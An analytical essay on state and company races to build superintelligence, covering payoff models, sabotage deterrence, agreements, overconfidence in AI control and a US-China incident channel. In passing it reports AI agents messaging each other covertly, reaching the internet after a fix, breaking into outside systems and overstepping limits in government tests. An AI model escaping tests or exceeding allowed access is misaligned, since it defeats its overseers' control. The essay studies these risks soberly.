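If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies score 1.78 on average and the three Chinese ones 0.74. An American official therefore has some evidence for thinking that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic also has some support for believing that it is more careful than its competitors, since it came first overall and in five of the six areas. But the experts scored Musk's xAI below two of the Chinese companies, and no company got higher than a D+ in existential safety, the area closest to loss of control. Japan's nuclear officials were in a similar position when they felt safe because their reactors differed from Chernobyl's. The difference was real, but it did not justify their feeling safe.

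The gap between American and Chinese companies may also partly reflect differences in how much they publish. The experts relied mainly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little. It tried to allow for this by explaining China's regulations to the experts. Four of the five companies that answered its survey were American, and the fifth was Z.ai.

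Outside graders can miss the same dangers that the companies miss. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a wide range of tests. Their evidence ran up to 3 June, but OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May. The institute could not check the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. Amodei conceded a similar point about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, when he wrote in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

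The experts were far less hopeful than the companies about future AI. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but the experts judged the industry's present efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their AI came close to certain danger limits. Some of the companies said their restraint now depended on what competitors did, which suggests that they feared falling behind rather than that they had become more confident in their safety methods.

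### Developers who admit the danger

Some heads of AI companies give high estimates of the danger from AI. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 percent. If loss of control is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that believed either figure applied to its own project would not build the system.

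But these figures concern AI in general, including other people's AI and deliberate misuse. Suppose the head of a company thinks it has a one-in-three chance of building a superintelligence first, and puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent if it does and 35 percent if a competitor does. The overall risk is then 25 percent. Someone who put the risk at 25 percent for every company would give the same answer in public. An interviewer would have to ask about the company's own risk and its competitors' risk separately to find out whether developers overrate themselves, and hardly anyone does.

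Musk's example also suggests that a developer can believe in the danger and do little about it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Better information about the risk would probably not change much at such a company. By contrast, many people at the leading companies want to slow down but feel they cannot do so alone. More than 1,300 employees have asked for the tools needed to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with only a gas pedal.

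Five months later, on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Clark's own company, Anthropic, had slowed down by postponing the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in the summer, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

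This is better evidence than a speech, because Anthropic gave something up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, so Anthropic has done on a small scale what Aschenbrenner hoped a leading country would do. Anthropic also judged its control inadequate for the next model, which an overconfident developer would be unlikely to do.

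The delay may still be far too short. Lifland calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland believes that making a superintelligence safe takes many years. If that is right, a company that expects to be ready for the next step in January may be overestimating how quickly it can solve the problem, even though it sees the problem clearly.

Engineers on a secret state project might recognise the same weaknesses and find it harder to get even six weeks. Anthropic had competitors, but no inspectors were searching for its data centres. A government breaking an agreement risks discovery every week its project continues, so it has a reason to prefer the advice of engineers who say the system is ready.

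## What does fear of a rival's AI lead a state to do?

A state whose rival keeps an agreement not to build superintelligence only has to worry about losing control of its own AI. If the state expects the rival to build one anyway, holding back no longer protects it, because the rival may use the AI to dominate it or may lose control of the AI and cause a disaster for everyone. The state's decision then depends heavily on whether it thinks its own AI or the rival's is safer. This comparison can push the state to race, but fear of the rival's AI can also lead it to sabotage the rival's project or support an agreement that stops it.

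### Racing a rival that is sure to build

Suppose, as before, that winning is worth W and that loss of control costs D, whoever built the AI. Let L be what a state loses if its rival builds the first superintelligence and keeps control of it. The state puts the risk of losing control at q_own for its own AI and at q_rival for the rival's. If it refrains, the rival is certain to be first, and the state expects

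−(1 − q_rival)L − q_rival × D

If it races, suppose it has an even chance of being first. Half the time the rival still wins, and the state is no better off than if it had refrained. The other half of the time its own AI comes first, which is worth

(1 − q_own)W − q_own × D

Racing therefore replaces the rival's AI with the state's own AI half the time. The gain from racing is half the difference between the two expressions:

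½[(1 − q_own)W + (1 − q_rival)L + (q_rival − q_own)D]

D now counts only in proportion to the gap between the two risks. If the risks are equal, it drops out. The other two terms are positive unless disaster is certain, so the state races however terrible the disaster would be. This holds whether or not the state's estimate of the danger is biased.

In the table below, W and L are 1 and D is 9. The third column shows what the same state would gain by building in secret while its rival complied.

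| Believed own risk | Believed rival risk | Gain from building if rival complies | Gain from racing if rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 40% | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.35 |
| 40% | 5% | −3.0 | −0.8 |

Suppose that the true risk of losing control of an AI is 20 percent for both sides. A state that puts both risks at 5 percent overestimates its own control and its rival's. If the rival is complying with their agreement, this error leads the state to break an agreement it would otherwise have kept. If the rival is building, the error makes little difference because the state would have raced anyway. A state that judges its own risk correctly but puts its rival's at 40 percent underestimates the rival's control. It still complies if the rival does, but its gain from racing a rival that is building doubles.

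The state in the last row thinks its rival would build AI much more safely than it would, so it would rather let the rival win than take a 40 percent risk itself. Moore and Healy's students similarly rated themselves below others after a hard quiz, though such a belief may seem odd for a government.

Even a state that fears its own AI more than its rival's may race, within limits. Setting the gain to zero and solving for q_own shows that the state should hold back only if its own risk exceeds

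[W + L + q_rival(D − L)] / (W + D)

With the values in the table and a rival risk of 20 percent, this comes to 36 percent, compared with 10 percent when the rival complies. If D is 99 instead of 9, the 36 percent falls to about 22 percent, only slightly above the rival's risk. The worse the disaster, the more the decision depends on which side the state thinks is more likely to cause it.

### Does racing add to the danger?

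The formula leaves out any extra risk that racing creates. Two states in a hurry may both skip safety work that a lone builder would do. If racing raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent on each side, the state expects to lose 2.7 by racing and 2.6 by letting the rival build alone at an unhurried pace, so it should hold back. In this example, about nine points of extra risk cancel the advantage of racing. But a government that trusts its engineers to work fast and safely may not expect any extra risk, so overestimating its own control would again affect its decision.

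The formula also takes the rival's decision as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say they think no rival is certain to race no matter what, so they take no position on whether a state should race against one that is. They think a state can make its rival substantially less likely to race by refraining, and that racing persuades the rival that it needs to race too. They saw no real race to AGI in 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models.

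Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and refraining alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A state then gains nothing by racing a rival that refrains, though it still does better to race one that races. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but under this ranking a state's reason to race depends on whether it expects its rival to race.

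### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to a race already under way, in which each state must decide when to deploy AGI. The model has two identical states that care only about expected value. The first to deploy takes all or nearly all of the prize, but a misaligned AGI ruins both states equally. More time for safety research makes ruin less likely.

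Let q be the chance of ruin and I the cost of deploying. When the winner takes everything, the first state to deploy expects a payoff of (1 − q)W − qD − I, where W is the prize and D is the loss from disaster. The other state expects −qD, because it gets no prize but suffers the same disaster. The difference is (1 − q)W − I, which does not depend on D. A state therefore wants to deploy before its rival if W exceeds I / (1 − q), but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if W exceeds (I + qD) / (1 − q).

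The paper's "suicide region" lies between these two values. There, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first. With a 20 percent chance of ruin, D at 9 and a cost of 0.4, a state would rush to deploy for any prize above 0.5, although deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 2.75. If the disaster were twice as bad, the 2.75 threshold would rise to 5 and the 0.5 threshold would stay the same. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

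The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state keeps the peace by not striking first, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Waiting in an AGI race does not protect a state in this way.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND found that enough danger can make cooperation stable. Their finding seems to conflict with this result because they modelled states deciding whether to start a race, while the newer paper assumes that the rival is already speeding up. Fear of disaster may therefore prevent a race but fail to stop one that has begun. The newer paper's result also depends on the assumption that both states suffer equally. If the builder suffered more than its rival, part of D would remain in the comparison and could still deter the builder.

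When each state believes its own safety methods are better, the last term in the racing formula is what the paper calls a "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks. If a state puts its own risk at 5 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, the premium is 3.15, more than three times the value of winning. That state would build a superintelligence that was worth nothing to it, just to keep its rival from building one. It would also become keener to race as it grew more worried about disaster.

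The paper finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The early emails between OpenAI's founders suggest a different motive, since the founders worried mainly about what Google's DeepMind might do with an AI it controlled. That fear falls under L, and it can drive a race between developers who think each other equally competent. A saviour premium can also be correct because, as the paper notes, rivals who invest different amounts in safety run different risks. A premium therefore does not prove overconfidence.

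### Accepting a risk to avoid a larger one

Katzke and Futerman describe a state that accepts a serious risk even though it doesn't believe it is better at control than its rival. In their example, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If the United States refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds the superintelligence, because it prefers a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 percent chance.

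The 20 percent here is the chance that China builds a superintelligence, not the chance that China loses control of it. In the racing formula, q_rival cancels out when L equals D, so if a state considers foreign domination as bad as extinction, neither its rival's competence nor overplacement affects its decision. Overestimating its own control, however, could be disastrous. If the true risk of the American project were 30 percent, the United States would do better to refrain, even by its own values.

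Katzke and Futerman do not recommend this choice, because they think both countries would be better off if neither built a superintelligence. The example assumes that an American project would remove the danger from China. If the project provoked China into building faster, the United States would face the risks of both projects.

Economists have found the same pattern in a model of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

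Such firms may sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A government could do the same. Its alarm about superintelligence would then be weak evidence that it intended to hold back, and its decision to race would be weak evidence that it felt safe.

The model also finds that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes doom more likely, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), analyses players who compete by doing something unsafe, which threatens them all if they cross an unknown threshold. It finds instead that adding players makes everyone less reckless, though having any competitor at all creates the danger. Theory therefore does not settle whether a race among five states would be more dangerous than a race between two. In Polborn's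 model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Players differ in how much they value winning, but a state that underestimated the danger would probably have a similar effect.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether personal risk makes people more careful in a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency,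 and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe put a player who won or tied at risk of a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the task. The risk equaled a maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The researchers set this maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs. With a maximum of 90 percent, for example, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe would lose everything nine times out of ten.

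Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10 percent treatment because their theoretical model suggested that differences would appear at lower risk. After accounting for what had happened earlier in each race, they found no significant direct effect of the maximum risk there either.

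The design may explain part of this. A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carried a risk of only about 10 percent, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Players could so get most of the advantage while taking a small part of the maximum risk, much as a state might go slightly over an agreed limit on AI.

The opponent's last move mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were more likely to choose Unsafe again later. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data after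 their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not prove cause and effect.

A setback also affected only the player who had it. A player who chose Safe and lost the race was in no danger from the winner's choices, whereas a state that refrains can still be destroyed in a disaster its rival causes. So the players had a better reason than states would to be deterred by their own risk, and many still took the risk. Because the same rules applied to both players, neither had reason to think the other was worse at avoiding setbacks. The experiment therefore shows that people can race without any overplacement, but it cannot show how much more they would race with it.

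### Sabotaging the rival's project

A state that fears its rival's AI can try to stop it without building its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to a superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would attack before its rival finished its AI.

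*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. States could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the supply chains for AI chips. They could do so because they feared the rival's power or feared that its AI would be misaligned.

These two fears combine in the racing model. With L at 1 and D at 9, a state that intends to refrain expects to lose 2.6 if it thinks its rival has a 20 percent risk of losing control, and 4.2 if it puts that risk at 40 percent. An attack with an even chance of stopping the rival's project reduces the expected loss by 1.3 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. If the state expects to lose 1.5 from retaliation, it attacks only in the second case. Overplacement can therefore start a conflict even when it does not make a state build anything.

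Sometimes a low opinion of the rival makes a state less inclined to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China may have no interest in attacking American AI projects. Its leaders might prefer to let the United States go first and copy the results, or might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by an American laboratory. Such doubts are reassuring if an American failure would harm China less than American dominance would, but frightening if the failure would be global. Mueller also argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the true state of the technology, so a state may attack a rival that it wrongly believes is close to a breakthrough.

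The threat of sabotage can matter even to a government that is certain it can control its own AI, but it may be too mild to deter that government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses no more when a rival sabotages its project than when it stops the project itself (reported in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). On this view, the penalty in the earlier formula for detection is zero. Leaving aside any worry about wasted money, a state that expects to gain from an undetected project then goes ahead unless detection is certain.

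Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to build. The state would have to spend heavily on defending its data centres, which leaves less for research. Rivals could also push the state towards safer methods by reserving their worst threats for the most dangerous ones, especially letting AI systems design their successors without human help. This would slow a confident government but not necessarily stop it.

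Other critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points to unclear red lines, poor visibility, and how hard it would be to prove who carried out an attack and to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible, because the attack itself stops the project. They think somewhat vague red lines can still deter, as the threat of an American response to a cyberattack on the power grid seems to do.

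The problem of visibility is harder to answer. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres may not reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence, since better algorithms can also produce a leap. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Intelligence agencies can also overestimate a rival's progress. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, it might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

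Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to a superintelligence. If intelligence agencies notice 80 percent of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival is not close, about seven in ten alarms will be false. A state that expects its rival to be reckless has more to lose by waiting for better evidence. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

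Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence unstable, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defence of the proposals, but it does not make sabotage any safer for a state acting alone on weak evidence.

Sabotage may also get harder with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states may defend their AI projects so well against cyberattacks and spies that only missiles could stop them, and a missile strike on a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, which are the easiest targets. The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it knows that others consider its project intolerable. A government that thought its own AI was obviously safe might not realise how frightening the project looked from abroad.

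In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon questions whether these extreme measures are necessary, since he doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that even a perfect missile defence would not stop every bomb that an enemy might smuggle in or deliver by submarine. If he is right, both W and L are much smaller between nuclear powers. With both at 0.2 instead of 1, the state would still gain slightly by racing an equally competent rival, but it would lose that gain if the race added even less than two points of risk.

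### Supporting an agreement that binds the rival

A race is usually worse for both sides than an agreement that both keep. With W and L at 1 and D at 9, a state that puts both risks at 20 percent expects to lose 1.8 in a race and nothing under such an agreement. The next table shows the expected loss from a race for states with other beliefs. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to comply for the state to do better by refraining, if there are no inspections or penalties.

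| Believed own risk | Believed rival risk | Expected loss in a race | Chance of rival compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 20% | 40% | 2.6 | 62% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.45 | none is high enough |
| 5% | 40% | 1.85 | none is high enough |

A state that thinks badly of its rival's engineers has more reason to want an agreement, because an agreement would stop them from building a superintelligence. But it also needs more trust before it will refrain, because it expects to suffer more if the rival cheats. Overplacement can therefore weaken self-deterrence even when the state judges its own risk correctly. For example, a state that sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will comply refrains if it thinks both sides are equally competent, but races if it thinks the rival is twice as dangerous.

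A state that instead overestimates control in general, putting both risks at 5 percent, expects to lose little in a race and would cheat on an unmonitored agreement. The state in the last row is the hardest to interpret. It would gladly sign an agreement to stop its rival's dangerous project, but would break the agreement if it could because it trusts its own project. Its diplomats could sincerely warn about the rival's AI while its engineers worked in secret, so its eagerness to sign is weak evidence that it will comply.

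Inspections can help with both problems by making a state more confident that its rival is complying and making its own cheating riskier. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead states to accept inspections, since neither side would stop its own work without a way to detect and prevent violations by the other. Methods such as checking where chips are and using AI to inspect data centres could eventually supplement spying and sabotage, and the threat of disabling a project would still back the agreement. Katzke and Futerman suggest a state could make a binding promise to refrain as long as its rival does. The experimental race offers slight support for this idea, because players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just played it.

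According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable monitoring can also make a state's fear of its own AI influence its decisions again. If a state knows that its rival is years away from deploying AGI, it no longer has to deploy first and can consider whether deploying is worthwhile in itself. D then has its full effect on the decision again, as does any error the state makes about its own control. But the same information becomes dangerous when a rival gets close, because a state that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in the hope of saving itself.

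Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept the necessary inspections. Civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine many of a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies first form a kind of cartel and set common standards that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. This might work for weapons, but a secret superintelligence project could run on civilian computers and look like a commercial one.

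Sharing the benefits of AI would make losing less frightening, and so reduce the urge to deploy early. In the preemption model, with the same 20 percent chance of ruin, D at 9 and cost of 0.4, the winner would have to give the loser about 45 percent of the prize for both states to wait as long as their common interest requires. A state would have to promise this before it won, and nobody could make it keep the promise if winning gave it the power to dominate everyone else.

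## What could narrow the gap between a state's confidence in itself and in its rivals?

If states judge the danger of their own AI correctly, an agreement between them needs fewer inspectors and milder penalties. A government can underestimate the risk from its own AI, overestimate the risk from its rival's, or be too certain of either estimate. Raising its estimate of its own risk would strengthen self-deterrence, while lowering its estimate of its rival's would mainly help to calm a race. Several remedies are possible, but there is hardly any direct evidence that they change what governments believe about losing control of AI.

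### Keeping score inside government

The American government leaves much of the judgement about safety to the companies. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that government reviews of AI models were voluntary, though the administration could intervene if a laboratory pressed on despite safety concerns. Asked about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Executives who are too confident to worry would see no reason to follow that advice.

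A government could have assessors from outside the project record how likely they think various failures are, then check those estimates against what happens. This would mainly correct overprecision, which is being too certain of one's own estimates. The officials Friedman studied made slightly better estimates after reading for two minutes about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Checking estimates can also reveal too little confidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian intelligence forecasts they checked were too cautious.

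Nobody can score a forecast about losing control of a superintelligence until it is too late, so assessors would have to forecast smaller events, such as whether a model will get out of a closed test or whether a monitor will notice. Suppose a project's engineers estimate a 5 percent chance that safeguards will fail in each of 20 such tests, and the safeguards fail in four. If the estimates were right and the tests were independent, the chance of four or more failures would be less than 2 percent. The project's leaders would then have good reason to distrust the engineers' estimate of the risk of losing control of a superintelligence too. They would learn much less from 20 successes, because a superintelligence might defeat safeguards that hold weaker systems.

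Assessors could look for overplacement by making the same forecasts about the rival's systems as about their own. They could also rate descriptions of safety plans without knowing which country each came from. If the ratings changed once the assessors found out, the government would know how much of its confidence came from national loyalty.

### Testing both sides' systems

Joint testing deals more directly with overplacement, because it gives each state better information about the other. In Moore and Healy's account, people rely more on their prior expectations when the evidence is poor. In the earlier example, a state gave its prior expectations a weight of 0.4 when judging its own AI and 0.8 when judging its rival's. If joint testing made its evidence about the rival's AI as good as its evidence about its own, the weight of 0.8 would fall to 0.4.

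| Case (true risk 40% for both) | Estimate of own risk | Estimate of rival's risk before joint testing | Estimate of rival's risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is harder than expected | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| Tests are falsely reassuring | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| State distrusts its rival | 26% | 56% | 48% |

In the first two cases the gap disappears, but the state still underestimates its own risk. When the tests are falsely reassuring, joint testing only leads the state to extend its mistaken confidence in itself to its rival. In the third case the state started with so little confidence in its rival that better evidence only narrows the gap from 30 points to 22.

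Joint AI tests between countries have been modest so far. Singapore's AI safety institute, which also released *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents could do routine tasks without leaking data. In another exercise, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for leaks in AI apps and found inadequate protection in some languages. But Singapore and South Korea are not rivals in a race to superintelligence, and leaking data is a much milder failure than escaping control.

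Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has produced more useful evidence, because an American model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3, both overstepped their limits in its tests. An official in Washington or Beijing who trusts the institute would find it hard to maintain that only the other side's AI misbehaves.

The United States and China may start by sharing methods for testing AI. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could reveal flaws that a state had missed in its own AI and so raise its estimate of the risk from that AI. But sharing methods would not show either side how the other's models had performed, so it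 would do less to reduce overplacement, a state's exaggerated belief that it controls its AI better than its rivals control theirs.

### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out probably made the proposal easier to discuss.

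Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but kept the term AI, according to the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

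The two governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent told Axios that the talks before the summit had at least covered uncontrolled AI agents. Exchanging information seems easier to agree on than common rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November, two months after accepting the channel, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

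A report of a rival's accident is evidence about both the rival and the technology that both sides use. Whether a state learns anything about its own AI from the report depends on what it already thinks of the rival. Suppose the state considers two possibilities equally likely. Either control is hard for everyone, and each side has a 40 percent chance of a serious accident, or control is manageable for careful developers, who have a 5 percent chance. If the state considers itself careful, it puts its own risk at 22.5 percent.

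Suppose a state puts its own risk of an AI accident at 22.5 percent, and then its rival has an accident. If the state thinks the rival is as careful as itself, the accident is eight times as likely if control is hard for everyone, and the state should raise its estimate of its own risk to about 36 percent. If it thinks the rival is so careless that it had a 40 percent chance of an accident whether or not control is hard, the state learns nothing about its own systems, and its estimate stays at 22.5 percent. Overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others, therefore makes a state's estimate of its own risk harder to correct.

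The channel could also discourage governments from reporting accidents. A government that reported every accident might look more careless than one that reported few, and its rival might conclude that its own AI was safer just because it had heard about more accidents from the other side.

### What accidents teach, and to whom

Bessent believes China has already learned from accidents with its own AI. He told Axios that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", referring to models that others can use and adapt, and mentioned an incident in which a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he is right, a failure at home led Beijing to see its own AI as more dangerous. But Bessent was guessing at what a rival government thinks. He also described Chinese models as "without guardrails" a few months after American models had broken into outside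 systems during tests.

In other fields, people have sometimes learned from accidents abroad. After Chernobyl, Italian voters turned against nuclear power, but Japan's nuclear industry, which had a promise of complete safety to defend, did not take the accident as a warning.

When their own country's AI fails, engineers tend to look for a mistake they can fix. They are often right, and fixing it makes the system safer. But a deeper problem can look like an ordinary bug at first, as it did to Anthropic after its models' break-ins. A government could ask the engineers to predict, before the next test, that the failure will not happen again. If its leaders think there is an even chance of a deeper problem, and a repeat is ten times as likely if there is one, a single repeat should make them 91 percent sure that the problem is deeper. OpenAI had such a warning in July, when its agents reached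 the internet again after the company had fixed part of the problem.

A state would also find it hard to explain away a rival's accident that its own engineers can reproduce. If Chinese engineers put a Chinese model through a test like OpenAI's and it escaped in the same way, Chinese officials could hardly blame American attitudes to safety. An incident channel would be much more useful for this purpose if the reports contained enough detail to repeat the test. A phone call saying that something had gone wrong would help in an emergency, but the other side would learn little from it.

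### Common scientific assessments

A government that wants to build an AI system can usually find experts who think its project is safe. This is harder when scientists from many countries have already agreed on an assessment of the risks. Such an assessment mainly affects a state's estimate of its own risk, because it describes dangers that come from the technology and would affect any country that built it.

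The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists three conditions for a severe loss of control, one of which is that the AI is inclined to undermine oversight. A head of government could ask the engineers which of these conditions would be absent from their project and how they know, since trust in the people running the project does not answer that question.

More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of research priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article published by the OECD. The 2026 edition had contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies and government safety institutes. It has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, but a government cannot learn how large its own risk is from a list of open research questions. The list is still useful against overprecision, because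 if experts are still working out how to measure a risk, a government should be suspicious of advisers who are sure that it is 2 percent.

An agreed assessment can be no more reliable than the evidence its scientists share. It cannot correct a mistake they all make, and governments may ignore it. It also includes only what all the scientists can accept, so it may leave out both the most and the least worried views.

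### How safer technology can lead to more danger

If states share safety methods as well as warnings, they may take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology first. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses an amount called enmity.

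In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold off. Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold off too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker, safer version.

If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent, both states start deploying that version, which they had been avoiding, partly because each expects the other to do so. With the example's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Even if the researchers cut the version's risk to just over 5 percent, the lowest the example allows, the chance of disaster would still be slightly higher than before they started.

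If a technology becomes safer, states may respond by deploying a more powerful version of it. This is called risk compensation, and drivers show it if they go faster because they are wearing a seat belt. Whether states do this depends on how much they fear losing to each other. If they are bitter enemies and already deploy the most powerful version, making it safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait until they can make a technology much safer before sharing their results, or to work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose that instead.

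The states in this model judge the risk correctly. If both mistook a 21 percent risk for 16 percent, they would act as if research had made the technology safer, and the chance of disaster would be about 22 percent. Correcting their error would bring that chance back to about 4 percent. But a more accurate belief can also make a state less restrained. If a state sees cheating as worthwhile only when it puts its own risk below 10 percent, a joint test that correctly lowers its estimate from 12 to 8 percent will make it willing to cheat.

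A different kind of sharing might help by changing what states want rather than what they believe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact prevents a race only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small.

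### When openness makes a race worse

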